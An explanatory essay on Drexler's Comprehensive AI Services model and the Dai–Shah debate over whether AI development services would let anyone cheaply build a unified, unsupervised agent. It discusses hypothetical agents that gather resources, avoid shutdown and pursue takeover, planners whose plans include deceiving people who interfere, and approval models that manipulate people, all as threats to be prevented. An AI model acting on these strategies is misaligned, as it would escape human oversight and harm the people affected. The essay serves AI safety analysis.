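# Whether automated AI development services would make unified autonomous agents cheap to build

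## What AI services, development services and unified agents are

Comprehensive AI services (CAIS) is a model of how artificial intelligence could match and exceed human ability at every task without becoming a single artificial mind. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) expected a large and growing collection of separate systems, each of which does a job for someone. Some of these systems would do the work of AI developers, so the collection would also produce new AI systems on request. Drexler contrasted this model with an older picture, which dates back to the 1960s and had become common in writing on AI risk. In that picture, a machine becomes good at designing machines, redesigns itself repeatedly, and ends up as a single superhuman agent with goals of its own.

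That last feature started a debate that is still unresolved. A supplier that can build any AI system to order can presumably build the superhuman agent too, and if the price is low, the two pictures are not very different.

Suppose a science textbook publisher orders a system from such a supplier to translate chemistry books from German into Portuguese. The system works well, and a year later the publisher orders a second one to run the whole business without supervision and make as much profit as possible.

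### Services

In Drexler's usage, a service is a task that an AI system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. He writes that services typically deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". His standard example is machine translation, where the job ends once the system has returned the translated text. The publisher's first order fits this example exactly.

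The bounds apply to the task, not to the system's knowledge. A translator of chemistry books works better if it knows chemistry thoroughly, and probably history and human motives as well. Drexler (2018), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a talk that shares its title with the later report, described a translator with superhuman knowledge of the whole world and still declined to call it an agent. It would be a mathematical function from one string of characters to another that people use repeatedly. On Drexler's account, training it harder for quality and low running cost would not widen its aims. Such training removes computation that does not help with translating, so a better translator is, if anything, more narrowly focused.

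### Development services

Building the translator is also a job with many parts. Basic research produces algorithms, network architectures and training methods for many purposes. Application developers choose among these components, combine them with existing systems, train the result on data for the task (here, German passages with their Portuguese versions), score its performance and revise the design. Testing, release, monitoring and upgrades follow, usually in overlapping loops. Before any of this, the developer has to find out what the publisher wants, so Drexler's list of tasks for advanced AI also includes interpreting requests, asking for clarification and proposing designs.

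A development service is an AI system, or a group of them, that performs such tasks on request. Engineers can automate the tasks one at a time and began doing so long ago. In a later essay, *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, Drexler recalls that researchers once worked out by hand, for every family of models, the gradients used to adjust a network during training, until software took over. By 2017 other programs were searching for better network designs and training rules, although people still had to define the range of options to search.

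If AI can eventually take over every human task, it can also take over the parts of AI research that people still do. Better tools then help build better tools. Drexler calls this recursive improvement, but he sees no "self" in it because the progress is spread across a whole field of loosely connected work, as it is among human researchers.

The automation of AI development is now well advanced but uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses a scheme from the research group Epoch AI that divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating. By mid-August, the company's research organization was getting 3.1 working days of effort from AI agents for every human working day. Code was the agents' largest category of work in January, and by August they were also doing much more technical help and monitoring of training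 runs. High-level planning remained a tiny share of their output. People intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported OpenAI's November figures, which showed that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models.

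Other developers are moving the same way. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company hands a growing share of its development work to AI, and that its engineers produce eight times as much code as their 2021–2025 average. Anthropic says it does not yet have a system that can design and develop its own successor unaided. The full development service, which would take any order from the first conversation to the finished product, is therefore still a projection. The parts that exist are strongest in the middle of the process, while people still choose what to build and judge whether it is good enough to release.

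Drexler's report left many readers with the impression that developers would train a separate model from scratch for each task. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years later, points out that this would be wasteful. Developers now train one very large general model and adapt it to particular tasks with a comparatively small amount of further training, known as fine-tuning. The essay uses invented figures to show how this changes the economics. If automating each task cost $1 trillion, companies would automate the economy slowly, starting with the most profitable jobs. If a general model cost $999 billion and each adaptation $1 billion, automating the first task would still cost $1 trillion, but each later task would cost only $1 billion.

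Both of the publisher's orders therefore start with a general model. To make the translator, a developer tunes that model and then shrinks it to reduce running costs. The essay's contrasting case is an AI chief executive, a job in which broad ability may be so valuable that shrinking the model would not be worth the saving.

### Why "comprehensive" stands in for "general"

In Drexler's model, no single service has to be good at everything. When a client wants something that no existing service does, a development service builds a new one, perhaps by training a model or by combining existing services. Any gap in what the collection can do is therefore temporary. In the 2018 talk, Drexler said that the C in CAIS "does the work of the G" in AGI (artificial general intelligence). He wanted a different term because people who hear "AGI" tend to assume an agent.

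Drexler compared the "comprehensive" in Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) to "infinite", a limit that a growing set of services approaches. By definition, CAIS includes any service a general agent could provide, so anyone who claims that such an agent could provide services CAIS could not either misunderstands the model or denies that it is feasible or coherent.

In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) diagrammed the main proposals for safe AI, showing what each system decides, observes and optimizes. They drew CAIS as a network in which one service's output becomes another's input. One service might supply a model of the world, another plans and a third decisions, and some services might train others. Each service had its own short-term objective and could be seen as a small agent, but they found that the system as a whole did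 not fit naturally into an approach that starts from a single decision-maker.

### Unified agents and their near relations

The second order is for a unified agent, a single system that pursues broad, long-term goals in the world, with general abilities and little human direction. Discussions of CAIS often confuse unified agents with other things that people call agents.

Some services are agents that act in the world, and CAIS treats them as products like any other. Drexler is inclined to use the word "agent" for any system that is best thought of as directed toward goals, plans, and interacts with its surroundings. A self-driving car fits this description, as do many other products that people want. The car makes decisions in traffic with no time to consult anyone, but its job is to drive one vehicle on particular streets.

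A general model in a harness is harder to classify. The harness is the software around a model that lets it plan, use tools, keep notes and act repeatedly without a new human request. OpenAI's coding agents work this way, and some of them start further agents to share the work. Their abilities are broad, but a researcher sets the task and the task ends. In his essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler treats such "agentic" workflows as organized, task-focused behavior and as a sign that AI is developing along the lines he described, though he grants that unified agents may also be developed. His description fits the coding agents fairly well, but a harness does not limit how long or how broad a task may be. If someone tells the same model, in the same harness, to run the publishing house indefinitely, the result is close to a unified agent, provided the model is capable enough.

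Drexler's own definition of an "AGI agent" is stricter than either. The 2019 report describes "a single, conceptually-opaque, self-modifying agent" that pursues, or is likely to pursue, goals in the world. The agent contains the mechanisms of AI development, hidden from view, and uses them to modify itself. In CAIS, development happens outside the product, in stages that people can inspect.

A system could run the publisher's business for decades without meeting this definition. Its parts might be separate and visible, such as a planning service connected to an executing one, and its trained parameters might never change. It would still be a unified agent in the sense that matters to the publisher and to anyone the business harms. Drexler expects agents that meet the strict definition to come late, partly because they are difficult to build and offer no practical advantage. Much of the dispute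 is about whether his reasons also apply to unified agents in the looser sense.

### The two orders compared

Drexler describes ordinary development objectives as bounded in purpose, scope of action, resources and permissible side effects. The translation order easily specifies all four. The business order specifies only the purpose, and "as much profit as possible" has no upper limit. Profit depends on prices, wages, authors, rivals, tax rules and whether a regulator is paying attention, so almost any action could be relevant. The customer could have included a budget and a list of forbidden methods, but did not.

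The time span also differs. A translation job ends when the document is translated, while running a business has no set end. Drexler accepts, with conditions, the argument, popularized by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that a capable agent with goals that extend indefinitely into the future has reason to gather resources and keep itself running, because both help with nearly any such goal. These pursuits are useful to a system that maximizes profit year after year, but they distract from the work of a translation service and make it worse.

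The developer can also test the translator on passages it has never processed, release a fixed version and upgrade it later, and an editor can read its output. The second order rules out such supervision from the start. In Drexler's alternative, which he illustrated in the talk with a military example, AI services lay out good options with their trade-offs and people choose among them. The publisher could have the business run that way, with one service to forecast demand, another to draft the price list, a third to buy paper within a monthly budget, and an owner who makes the larger decisions. The publisher's order requires a unified agent because its goal is open-ended and it rules out oversight, not because running a business requires one.

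Those features come in degrees. The owner might let the purchasing service set its own budget, then have prices change automatically with the forecasts, then review the results only once a quarter, and later only once a year. It would be hard to say at which step the services became an agent. Drexler concedes this in the 2019 report: "There is no bright line between safe CAI services and unsafe AGI agents."

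The profit-maximizing business also appears in the report, which gives "money-maximizers" as an example of the open-ended agents that people may well build and says that they present particularly difficult problems. In the talk, Drexler foresaw "some nasty scenarios" if a learning system had free access to the internet, the aim of making money and no checks. His definition of comprehensive services includes "the service of building unaligned AGI agents", meaning agents whose goals conflict with what people want. Both of the publisher's orders go to the same supplier, which starts from the same general model and uses the same tools, so it is unclear what would stop a service that can fill the first order from filling the second.

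## Drexler's position: agents can be ordered, but they come late and into a prepared world

Drexler expects that development services will be able to build unified agents and that somebody will probably ask for one. He does not claim that anything in the technology would stop the supplier from filling the publisher's second order. His defence is that by the time such an agent exists, the world could have had very capable services for a while and used them to prepare.

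### What Drexler grants

In section 12.10 of the 2019 report, Drexler reasons that services able to develop AI at a superhuman level could presumably also build a classic AGI agent, making one easier to get. He thinks AGI will probably come about "unless actively prevented", because many people want to realize that old dream. In section 13.3 he includes unaligned agents among the products on offer, and in section 14.4 he warns that such agents could endanger humanity's survival if they are not properly directed or constrained.

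Drexler accepts in section 6.9 that a combination of services could behave like a single agent, by design or by accident. He expects harmful interactions among services to be routine, and he expects researchers to be familiar with them before facing anything like a world-transforming agent.

Drexler writes in section 29.4 that a comprehensive collection of services could supply superintelligent agents "absent imposed constraints". The services do not come with those constraints, so someone, such as a provider that screens its orders, would have to add them.

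In the abstract of his 2019 report, Drexler remarks that self-modifying agents lose their practical value even as they become easier to build. If agents become less useful, fewer people will want one, but if they become easy enough to build, a weak motive is enough. Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 Years*, Drexler wrote that dangerous agents could emerge "with relative ease, and perhaps unavoidably". His reasons for thinking that the world could cope with them are spread across the 2019 report and form a five-step argument.

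### 1. Whatever could build a self-improving agent could first improve ordinary AI development

Drexler bases section 11 on the order of events in the older picture of runaway AI. In that picture, a system first becomes skilled at designing AI, and only later becomes superhumanly good at modeling the world, setting world-changing goals and planning a seizure of power. In between, developers have a system that is excellent at designing AI but cannot yet threaten anyone.

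By then developers would have experience training and running weaker systems of the same kind. They would also have plenty of ordinary work for the new system, such as searching for better network designs or tuning the publisher's translator. They could instead seal the system up and let it improve itself, but Drexler sees no compelling reason to do that. Engineers generally do better with separate parts that they can test and replace.

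A developer in a hurry might still choose the sealed system if human supervision slowed development, but Drexler argues that it need not slow it much. A new training algorithm does nothing until someone applies it, so basic research can move quickly with few people involved. Applications do need human guidance, but developers have to consult customers anyway to find out what to build.

In section 30, Drexler considers a harder case, in which the design skill exists only inside an opaque system that nobody trusts. Developers would go back to saved copies of earlier, harmless versions and repeat the development with changes. They would then have various systems compete to produce the smallest program that can learn a wide range of test jobs, such as translation, robot control and theorem proving, given data and computing power. He calls this program a learning kernel. Every stored fact makes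 the kernel larger, so the competition would remove nearly all knowledge of the world, such as geography, history and chemistry, including whatever a hostile plan would need.

Drexler offers this method only as an example. It depends on developers having kept the early copies and being willing to return to them while their rivals keep advancing. The industry has since taken a different approach, because it starts from general models that already contain a great deal of knowledge about the world.

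### 2. Services supply the same value, so the practical motive for an agent is weak

People have given two reasons why AGI agents might be unavoidable. One is that self-improving AI would turn into such agents almost by itself. Drexler's account of recursive improvement is meant to rebut this. The other is that agents would be so valuable that nobody could resist building them. Drexler replies in section 12 that people value AI for what it does, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or caring for a patient, and that if services can do all of these things, agents would add nothing to what AI can do for people.

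This is harder to believe for very broad tasks. In section 28, Drexler discusses an example that the AI safety researcher Nate Soares had used as a warning, in which someone tells a superintelligent system to cure cancer without harming the patient. The instruction doesn't forbid the system from stealing what it needs or kidnapping people for experiments. Drexler finds it difficult to imagine developers treating cancer research as one task for one system. The work includes inventing laboratory techniques, modeling cells, choosing among rival proposals and treating patients. Different systems could do these jobs, and some could look for faults in the others' plans. The law already requires people to oversee much of this research, so oversight is part of the job. Research could then go very fast without any system having the goal of ending cancer.

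The cancer example supports the claim that the work does not require an agent, but leaves open whether customers would prefer one. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, agrees in a summary of Drexler's report that services will come first, but expects a single agent to outperform them at most tasks once someone can build it. Richard Ngo, in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), calls the ideas important but is skeptical of many of the conclusions.

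Drexler also admits that scientific curiosity and long-standing ambition, not just usefulness, will encourage people to build agents with open-ended goals of their own. He considers these motives weaker than military competition, economic competition and the wish to improve people's lives, none of which in itself requires such an agent. He may be right about governments and large companies, but a lack of practical value would do little to discourage an enthusiast, who may be able to afford an agent if the services make them cheap to build.

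### 3. An agent must contain the same functions, so it is no simpler

Drexler argues in section 13 that one self-improving machine would be no simpler to build than thousands of services and the arrangements that connect them, and that calling it an agent only hides its complexity. A machine that can improve itself without limit must contain something that does all the work of automated AI research. If it can also do any task, it must contain the equivalent of every service and some means of coordinating them.

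The agent's builder must also fit all these functions together inside one autonomous system and ensure that the system's goals lead it to do every useful task and nothing harmful. A supplier of separate services can deal with the purpose of one task at a time.

Writers who expect an agent to come first often assume an unexplained breakthrough in machine learning. Drexler replies that one could assume the same breakthrough in a services model. Anything that makes a general agent possible would also make better services possible, and people could use those services without anyone first combining them into one system.

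This argument works best against the strict kind of AGI agent, which contains its own means of development. The publisher's agent could instead order a new forecasting tool from the supplier, as any other customer would, and so leave most of the complexity outside itself. In his later review of the report, Drexler also wrote that large language models had undercut his argument about complexity "significantly (but not decisively)" by showing how a single system can have very broad abilities.

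### 4. Very capable services come first and can build defences

If services are at least as useful as an agent and no harder to build, they should arrive earlier. Drexler argues in section 29 that people who meet a superintelligent agent would therefore already have superhuman advice and superhuman security services. They could give the security services far more computing power, information and equipment than any new agent would have. Discussions of AI risk had usually imagined people facing such an agent with no comparable AI on their own side.

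In section 32, Drexler describes using these advantages for "unopposed preparation", which takes place before any hostile agent of comparable ability exists to interfere. The preparation window opens when very capable services arrive and closes when the first dangerous unified agent appears. He expects civilizations to gather resources for much the same reason as Bostrom's long-term agents, and he thinks the amount available for defence could be enormous.

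The first of the preparation's four elements is a series of design contests between AI systems, in which red teams invent attacks and blue teams invent defences. The simulations would favour the attackers when judging which kinds of attack work, but would give the defenders far more resources. This reflects the situation Drexler has in mind, where nobody knows what a future agent might invent but the defenders have had a long head start. The contests would continue until they had covered nearly the full range of possible technologies, at least as designs.

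The second element is to have security services based on the results of the contests in place, with resources to spare, before any agent could test them. A defence that exists only as a design would be of little use against an agent that acts quickly.

The next step is surveillance of physical capabilities, which is meant to set a reliable upper limit on what an untrustworthy party could physically do. An inspector could check what equipment and materials an agent controls without having to work out what it wants, which may be impossible.

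The last element is physical enforcement, with enough force to stop a threat before it develops. Drexler notes that crude enforcement might require harsh intervention or tight limits on everyone's physical resources, but he hopes better designs would allow milder measures.

In a world with all four elements, an agent could have hostile goals and still be unable to act on them, so the plan does not require anyone to have solved the problem of giving a superintelligent agent the right goals. Drexler prefers this plan to one common in earlier writing, in which a single benevolent agent takes control of the world and runs it according to human values. He doubts that people could agree on how to define those values or would trust any system to apply them, and he expects powerful governments would attack such a project before it succeeded.

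Drexler's defences are mainly physical, so an agent that needs factories or weapons would face them. But the publisher's agent could fix prices with a rival's agent, or mislead a regulator, without controlling any equipment that an inspector would find suspicious. Preventing that is a different task from preventing a physical takeover, though ordinary law might deal with it, perhaps with help from other AI services.

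Drexler calls section 32 an abstract sketch and says that it raises more questions than it can explore. He sets aside how people would perceive the security services, what they would want from them and how the world would move to such a system. Countries already face a version of the perception problem. When one country buys a weapon for defense, its neighbor may see preparation for an attack and arm as well. Drexler wants services that are impartial and can only defend, but he does not say who would run them or who would oversee the people in charge. In his 2018 talk he said that the world would have to turn surveillance into something "actually attractive and benign", and he returned to security and privacy in a 2024 essay on "structured transparency" in his newsletter, *AI Prospects*.

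### 5. An agent that arrives late has great abilities but no monopoly on them

Bostrom listed several "superpowers" that a superintelligent agent might have, including hacking, strategic planning, social manipulation and the development of new technology. Drexler points out in section 31 that, by Bostrom's definition, an agent has a superpower only if its ability in that area substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilization, so no two agents can have the same superpower at once. Drexler uses the word "supercapability" for an ability that is enormous by present standards but need not exceed everyone else's.

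A program that could hack into any of today's computers, for example, would have a superpower if it appeared tomorrow. If it appeared after equally good programs had spent several years finding and repairing the same weaknesses, it would be just as skilled but could do far less. Drexler adds in section 32.4 that practical operating systems can already offer mathematically proven guarantees of security, though a proof protects only the software it covers.

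The same reasoning applies to the publisher's agent. It may set prices better than any human manager, but if its competitors and the competition authority use services of similar quality, its skill gives it no special power over the market. In the talk, Drexler considered the most extreme case, an AI system that plans to take over the world. The plan would require overthrowing the government of China on the first attempt, without knowing what surveillance or AI that government has. He concluded that an intelligent system would not recommend the plan.

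All of this assumes opponents of roughly equal ability, which Drexler does not guarantee. In section 31.2 he says that AI-driven research could open a large gap between the leading developer and the second, and in section 34.3 that a leader whose own tools keep improving quickly could end up with most of the strong capabilities. His model fits both a concentrated industry and a dispersed one. He finds it hard to imagine any single system containing more AI capability than the rest of the world, but a leading company or state might have an advantage that no single system has. An agent built with that advantage, or one that gained control of the leader's services, could have something close to a superpower.

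### Which steps are predictions and which are advice

Drexler says in section 4 that the services model is both a description of how AI is developing and a recommendation for how to develop it. He calls the two "closely aligned" and considers this fortunate, because people adopt safety measures more readily when the measures fit what they already do. He does not say which parts of the five-step argument are description and which are recommendation, though the difference affects how strong a conclusion each part can support.

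Drexler predicts that a self-modifying agent would have little practical value beyond what services offer and would be no simpler to build. Evidence from markets and engineering could show either prediction to be wrong. The proposal to hold design contests and install defences is advice, which may be good but protects no one unless somebody follows it. Drexler also predicts that a late agent will lack a monopoly, but this holds only where several parties have comparable capabilities.

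In sections 29.3 and 32.2, Drexler writes that capable services "will (or readily could)" precede superintelligent agents. This phrase combines a forecast ("will") with a weaker claim that developers have the option ("readily could"), which they can decline. He is similarly careful when he says that new skill at designing AI "might best" go toward automating the development of services. If only the weaker claim is true, a safe order of events is available, but someone still has to persuade developers to choose it.

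### Why the delay and its use both matter

Drexler's conclusion requires that dangerous agents come late enough for defences to be built first, and that people start building those defences early enough to finish. Suppose that services good enough to design the defences arrive in January, and that installing the defences takes three years. If somebody builds a dangerous agent that March, the world will have little more than plans. Now suppose that the agent comes ten years later, but governments have spent those years on economic growth and new weapons. The world will still lack suitable defences, and the agent may be able to hire the services for itself.

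Drexler doesn't estimate either length of time in section 32. His argument about complexity gives only the order of development. If a unified agent consists of services plus the work of joining them, the services will be ready first, but joining them could take anywhere from a few days to ten years. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety, raised this problem in a comment on Shah's summary and asked what would create the period of unopposed preparation.

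Drexler expresses more confidence in the order of development than in the defences against agents. In the report's afterword, he calls it "a robust conclusion" that people should expect diverse superintelligent services to precede and surround advanced general agents. In the talk, he said stability would be possible "if we take the right measures beforehand" and if many different parties have compatible goals.

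Some people might build a dangerous agent during the window regardless of what everyone else does. Drexler writes in section 28.5 that if safety need not slow development much, unsafe development is best viewed as "a bad-actor risk". In section 33.5 he puts the actions that lead to the classic dangers of AGI agents in the same class, so bad actors include reckless people as well as those who intend harm. In the talk he said that the growing power of bad actors is what scares him. On this view, the remedy is to detect and restrain such people, and AI services could help with that.

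The publisher would belong to this class even though it only wants to make money. How well the description fits depends on the condition in section 28.5. Ordering an unsupervised agent is reckless if supervised services earn about as much. But if supervision takes a large share of the profit, ordinary companies have a commercial reason to do without it, and the security services would have to restrain many businesses instead of a few offenders.

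## Wei Dai's objection: an agent would be built almost at once

Drexler's plan needs a period in which the world has very capable AI services and no dangerous agent. In January 2019, Rohin Shah published a summary of Drexler's report on the discussion site LessWrong, and Wei Dai commented that the report doesn't explain why such a period would occur. In his replies, Shah sometimes gave his own view and sometimes guessed what Drexler would say.

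### Why anyone would wait

Dai asked why people would hold back from building an agent once the services existed. Somebody could combine several services into an agent, or use services to design one. The agent would then be built at nearly the same time as the services, leaving no window for preparation. Dai concluded that section 32 of the report, which describes the defences, is either wrong or must be read in a way that makes it irrelevant to strategy.

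The problem is worse because the agent is software, which the supplier can deliver as soon as it works, while many of the defences have to be manufactured and deployed around the world. Even if services designed both in an afternoon, the publisher could have its agent years before any government had its defences.

Drexler wrote that there is "no compelling, practical motivation" to build self-modifying agents, since services would do the same work with less difficulty and risk. Dai answered that the chance to take over the world before the defences were ready would be a compelling motive for many people. If so, announcing a plan for strong defences could make matters worse by giving them a deadline.

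Shah expected Drexler to reply that a hastily built agent would not let anyone take over, because it would not be much more capable than all the services around it. People might attempt a takeover with services alone, and might succeed, but Shah thought the report was arguing only about accidents with agents, not malicious use. The expected reply weakens Dai's point about motive, because a would-be conqueror who could get the same power from services would have little reason to hand the campaign to an agent that might not obey. The conqueror would still have a reason to use an agent if it acted faster than a person directing services, or if there were too few trusted people to direct them. The exchange did not settle whether either condition holds.

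Dai doubted that Shah had described Drexler's position correctly. If agents were no more capable than services, Dai argued, the police and armed forces that dealt with criminals and enemies using services could deal with agents too, and Drexler would not have needed to discuss defences against agents at such length. The text is less clear than Dai suggested. Section 32 is mainly about agents, but Drexler also writes there about physical security against "unaligned or hostile actors", which would include people. That reading raises a different problem, because hostile people could have services from the first day and the preparation might face opposition throughout.

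### Whether long-term planning comes last

The only possible reason for a delay that Dai found in the report is Drexler's claim, in section 12, that AGI agents, unlike services, require conceptual breakthroughs. Drexler does not name the breakthroughs or explain why they would take long. In one passage he only reports a widespread opinion that they are needed, and in another he says they are needed both to build an agent and to use it safely. A reckless builder could skip the safety breakthroughs, and services that do AI research better than people could presumably help find the others.

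Shah's more specific reason was that the AI methods of 2019 produced systems that optimized over a limited period, and it was unclear how to use them to build one that planned very far ahead. Joining bounded services together looked much easier. Shah could think of one fairly plausible exception, in which developers use reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding success, in an environment so complex that only a long-term planner does well. Shah thought Drexler had paid too little attention to this case.

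Dai pointed out that in 2019 it was unclear how to do a lot of things, including many that comprehensive services would require, and asked why long-term planning should come last. Shah shared Drexler's intuition that such planning was fundamentally harder but could not fully explain why. One possible reason was that machine learning seemed very good at learning tasks and very bad at explicit reasoning. Another was that people tend to build systems from parts they understand, which works well for services and less well for planning over decades. Dai found it plausible that strategic planning would be among the last services to arrive, but noted that Drexler did not seem to make this argument.

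This argument would be awkward for Drexler because his defences also use strategic planning. He relies on superhuman strategic advice and on security services with far more resources for planning than any attacker, so the defenders need much the same planner as Dai's agent. If good planners arrive early, both sides can have them at once. If they arrive late, people could still prepare with simpler services, for example by designing sensors or repairing software, but without the advice that Drexler counts on.

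We can learn only from experience when planning will arrive relative to other services. Drexler's later review of his report gives Dai some support. He wrote that large language models may have made general agents easier to develop than people had thought.

### A planner, an executor and an internet connection

Shah originally offered the main example in the exchange as a defence of Drexler, suggesting that any long-term task could be divided between two services. A plan maker would think for an hour and produce a plan, and a plan executor would take a plan in progress and carry out the next step. Each would have a time limit. Together they would be generally intelligent, but Shah claimed that the combination would not develop the usual dangerous subgoals, such as gathering resources and avoiding shutdown, because nothing in it optimized over the long term.

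Dai later described how someone could build an agent from the same two parts. They would connect a plan maker to a plan executor, and give the executor internet access so that it could call on other services when needed.

The publisher might describe its business to the plan maker and ask for the plan that would earn the most money over ten years. An hour later, the plan maker would return a list of steps and stop. The executor would carry out one step, perhaps by signing a contract with a printer, and also stop. A simple program would then start the executor again for the next step. If a step required a skill the executor lacked, such as forecasting school budgets, the executor would buy the forecast from another service or order a new forecasting tool from the development supplier. Dai's sketch does not include revising the plan, but the same program could send the day's results to the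 plan maker every evening and ask for a new version. Coding agents already work broadly this way.

This system runs the business for ten years, even though each part stays within its time limit. The plan maker must finish its work within an hour, but its plan can cover a much longer period. The long-term goal comes from the publisher's request, and the program keeps the system working toward it by repeatedly starting the two services.

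Dai disputed the claim about dangerous subgoals with a version of the cancer example. If someone asked the plan maker for a plan to cure cancer, the time limit would not stop it from returning a plan that would cause human extinction, including steps for deceiving anyone who might interfere. A person who read the plan could reject it, but Dai was imagining a builder who wanted an agent as quickly as possible. This builder had therefore removed the part of the planner that makes plans suitable for people and optimized the planner to write plans for a machine to carry out directly.

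Shah conceded the point: "I definitely said the wrong thing there." The dangerous subgoals would be in the plan, not in the service that wrote it. Shah still felt this made them easier to deal with. A user could ask for a plan that followed the intention of the request rather than its literal wording, and problems are easier to find in a plan than in an opaque system. If these precautions were easy enough, they could become standard practice, and a builder would gain little by leaving them out.

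Dai's argument succeeds on the narrower issue. Limits on the parts do not limit what the parts do together, as Drexler accepts. Whether builders would keep the precautions depends on what they cost. Having a manager read a ten-page plan once costs almost nothing. But if the publisher's system rewrites its plan every evening and acts thousands of times a day, the publisher would need a staff to check everything, and it ordered an unsupervised agent to avoid paying for one. Even if most builders kept the precautions, one capable builder who skipped them could leave everyone without time to prepare.

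### Not before services, or well after them

Dai still only vaguely understood Shah's reasons, and asked whether it would be fair to call this an important crux (a point that a larger disagreement depends on) that Drexler had failed to argue for convincingly. Shah agreed that it was an important crux and that the arguments were not strong enough for everyone to accept Drexler's position. But Shah thought Drexler had argued for it, though in different terms from those usual on the site, and listed the sections of the report where Dai could find the arguments.

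Besides the argument about complexity, the list included sections on how ordinary research can lead to superintelligence, how strong optimization narrows a system's abilities, and how dividing work among specialized parts improves performance.

Dai replied that most of these sections show only that agents will not come earlier than services. They do not show that agents will come later. The difference is easy to see with dates. Let S be the date when services become good enough to design the defences, A the date of the first dangerous agent, and D the time it takes to build the defences. Drexler's arguments support the claim that A is not earlier than S:

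A ≥ S

His plan requires something much stronger:

A − S > D

If somebody assembles an agent on the day the services arrive, A equals S. Drexler's claim about the order still holds, but the world has had no time to prepare. This part of Dai's case is a matter of logic, so new evidence about AI cannot overturn it. Drexler could still give a separate reason to expect a long gap. For instance, if nobody wanted an agent, A could be much later than S however easy agents were to build. But Dai assumed that someone would be willing to build even an unaligned agent if it was easy enough, and Drexler largely grants this.

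Dai found one passage that might support a longer gap. In section 13.5, Drexler says that a builder who has the capabilities must still combine them in one autonomous system that modifies itself. Dai asked why this integration would add more than negligible complexity, when a builder could simply connect a planner, an executor and the internet.

Drexler's own account of services makes this question harder to answer. In section 13.3 he says that a complete set of services would include one that coordinates the others and gives users a seamless interface to them. Someone building an agent could buy that service and avoid much of the integration work. Drexler also argued, in emails that Shah posted with his permission, that whatever mechanisms integrate abilities inside an opaque agent should join services equally well. He meant this as a reason to think that services could match agents, but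 it also suggests that developers will have solved most of the problem of joining services by the time services are comprehensive.

Shah replied that Drexler would not call Dai's construction an AGI agent. Shah took the term to mean a system trained as a whole, so that all its intelligence served a single long-term goal. Nobody would have trained Dai's system that way, and its goal would depend on what people asked the plan maker to do.

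The difference also affects which precautions are possible. People could read the plans of Dai's system, or use a model of human approval to check that it had the right goal. An agent of Drexler's kind would be too opaque for people to read its plans, and it would not let anyone change its goal. A model of approval might not help either, because it would have to be the same kind of agent to supervise effectively. If the model's goal was to predict approval accurately, it might manipulate people to make their approval easier to predict. Shah considered this a marked difference between the two systems but admitted that it did not clearly solve any major problem.

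The difference would help a builder who wanted to be careful, but it does not restore the time to prepare. If Drexler's reasons for a late arrival apply only to opaque agents that modify themselves, looser constructions like Dai's could arrive years earlier, and defences would have to be ready for them. The harm such a system could do would depend on how good its planner was compared with everyone else's, which neither Dai nor Shah could know in 2019.

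### Restricting the planner

Peter McCluskey, another commenter, challenged Dai's assumption that a builder could obtain a powerful planner. At first McCluskey argued that Drexler would consider such a planner too dangerous. On this reading, CAIS requires good sense about which goals to give software, as well as a way to structure it. "Cure cancer" would be too broad a goal, so people would first have to break it into narrower tasks. Shah disagreed about the definition and counted a plan maker as a service as long as it had bounded results, resources and time.

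After rereading section 27, McCluskey proposed a more complicated picture, in which senior decision makers would have planning services powerful enough to produce plans with dangerously broad goals, and would probably restrict access to them. The services open to the public would presumably be too limited for random people to assemble into an agent. For example, combining a self-driving car, Google Translate, an aircraft designer and a theorem prover did not sound dangerous to McCluskey. But McCluskey had found no risks after only a few minutes of looking, and wanted more convincing evidence than that.

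Such a restriction would answer Dai, since the construction does not work without a good planner. But Drexler does not propose one in section 27.7, the passage McCluskey cites. He predicts there that senior decision makers will keep their authority, because handing AI increasingly high-level decisions would bring growing risks for shrinking benefits. This prediction is about which decisions leaders will leave to machines, not whether they would keep planning services away from other people. Leaders would also have to restrict the development services, which could otherwise build a new planner for anyone who asked.

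McCluskey noted that the proposal depends on the controversial assumption that relatively responsible organizations will develop comprehensive services well before anyone else can develop equally powerful AI. McCluskey considered this plausible but thought it one of the weakest parts of Drexler's analysis. The lead would also have to last until the defences were built. If building them took three years and a less careful developer caught up after one, the restriction would fail two years before the defences were ready.

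### Whether dangerous services come before protective ones

In a comment on Richard Ngo's *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, which appeared on 12 January 2019, Dai argued that the preparation window might not be a good time to prepare even if nobody built an agent. Many services that reduce risk seem to require high-level general reasoning, so Dai expected them to arrive later than the many risk-increasing services that only have to solve technical problems or optimize something narrow.

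An example had come up in the discussion of Shah's summary. Shah had suggested that services could help people judge how disruptive a new technology would be, or point out their blind spots. Dai asked how anyone would build a service that predicts disruption. There are few past cases to train it on, and lessons from old technologies may not apply to new ones in a changed society. A general-purpose reasoner might do it, but Dai argued that by the time one existed, AI would already have created many risky new technologies, and the reasoner could replace many of the narrower services. Shah did not know how to build such a service either.

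Shah then compared CAIS to a tree, with a complex task at the top that divides into simpler tasks until existing services can do each one. In these terms, Dai's worry was that crucial safety services might appear only near the top of the tree, or not at all, while it would be hard to limit access to the services lower down. Shah agreed and thought nobody was disputing the point.

Dai's reasoning seems strongest for protections that depend on broad judgment about people and society. It is weaker for narrower work, such as finding flaws in software or checking what equipment a factory owns, and Drexler's physical defences rely heavily on this kind of work. In a related discussion, another commenter suggested that "AI police" made up of services might be less effective than police that were agents, and Dai thought this likely. Shah replied that watching surveillance for broken rules is a bounded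 task that people were already automating. Dai asked who would deal with the threats that got past the surveillance. Shah hoped that people could divide that work too, into tasks that no longer looked like an agent's work, but did not say what the tasks would be.

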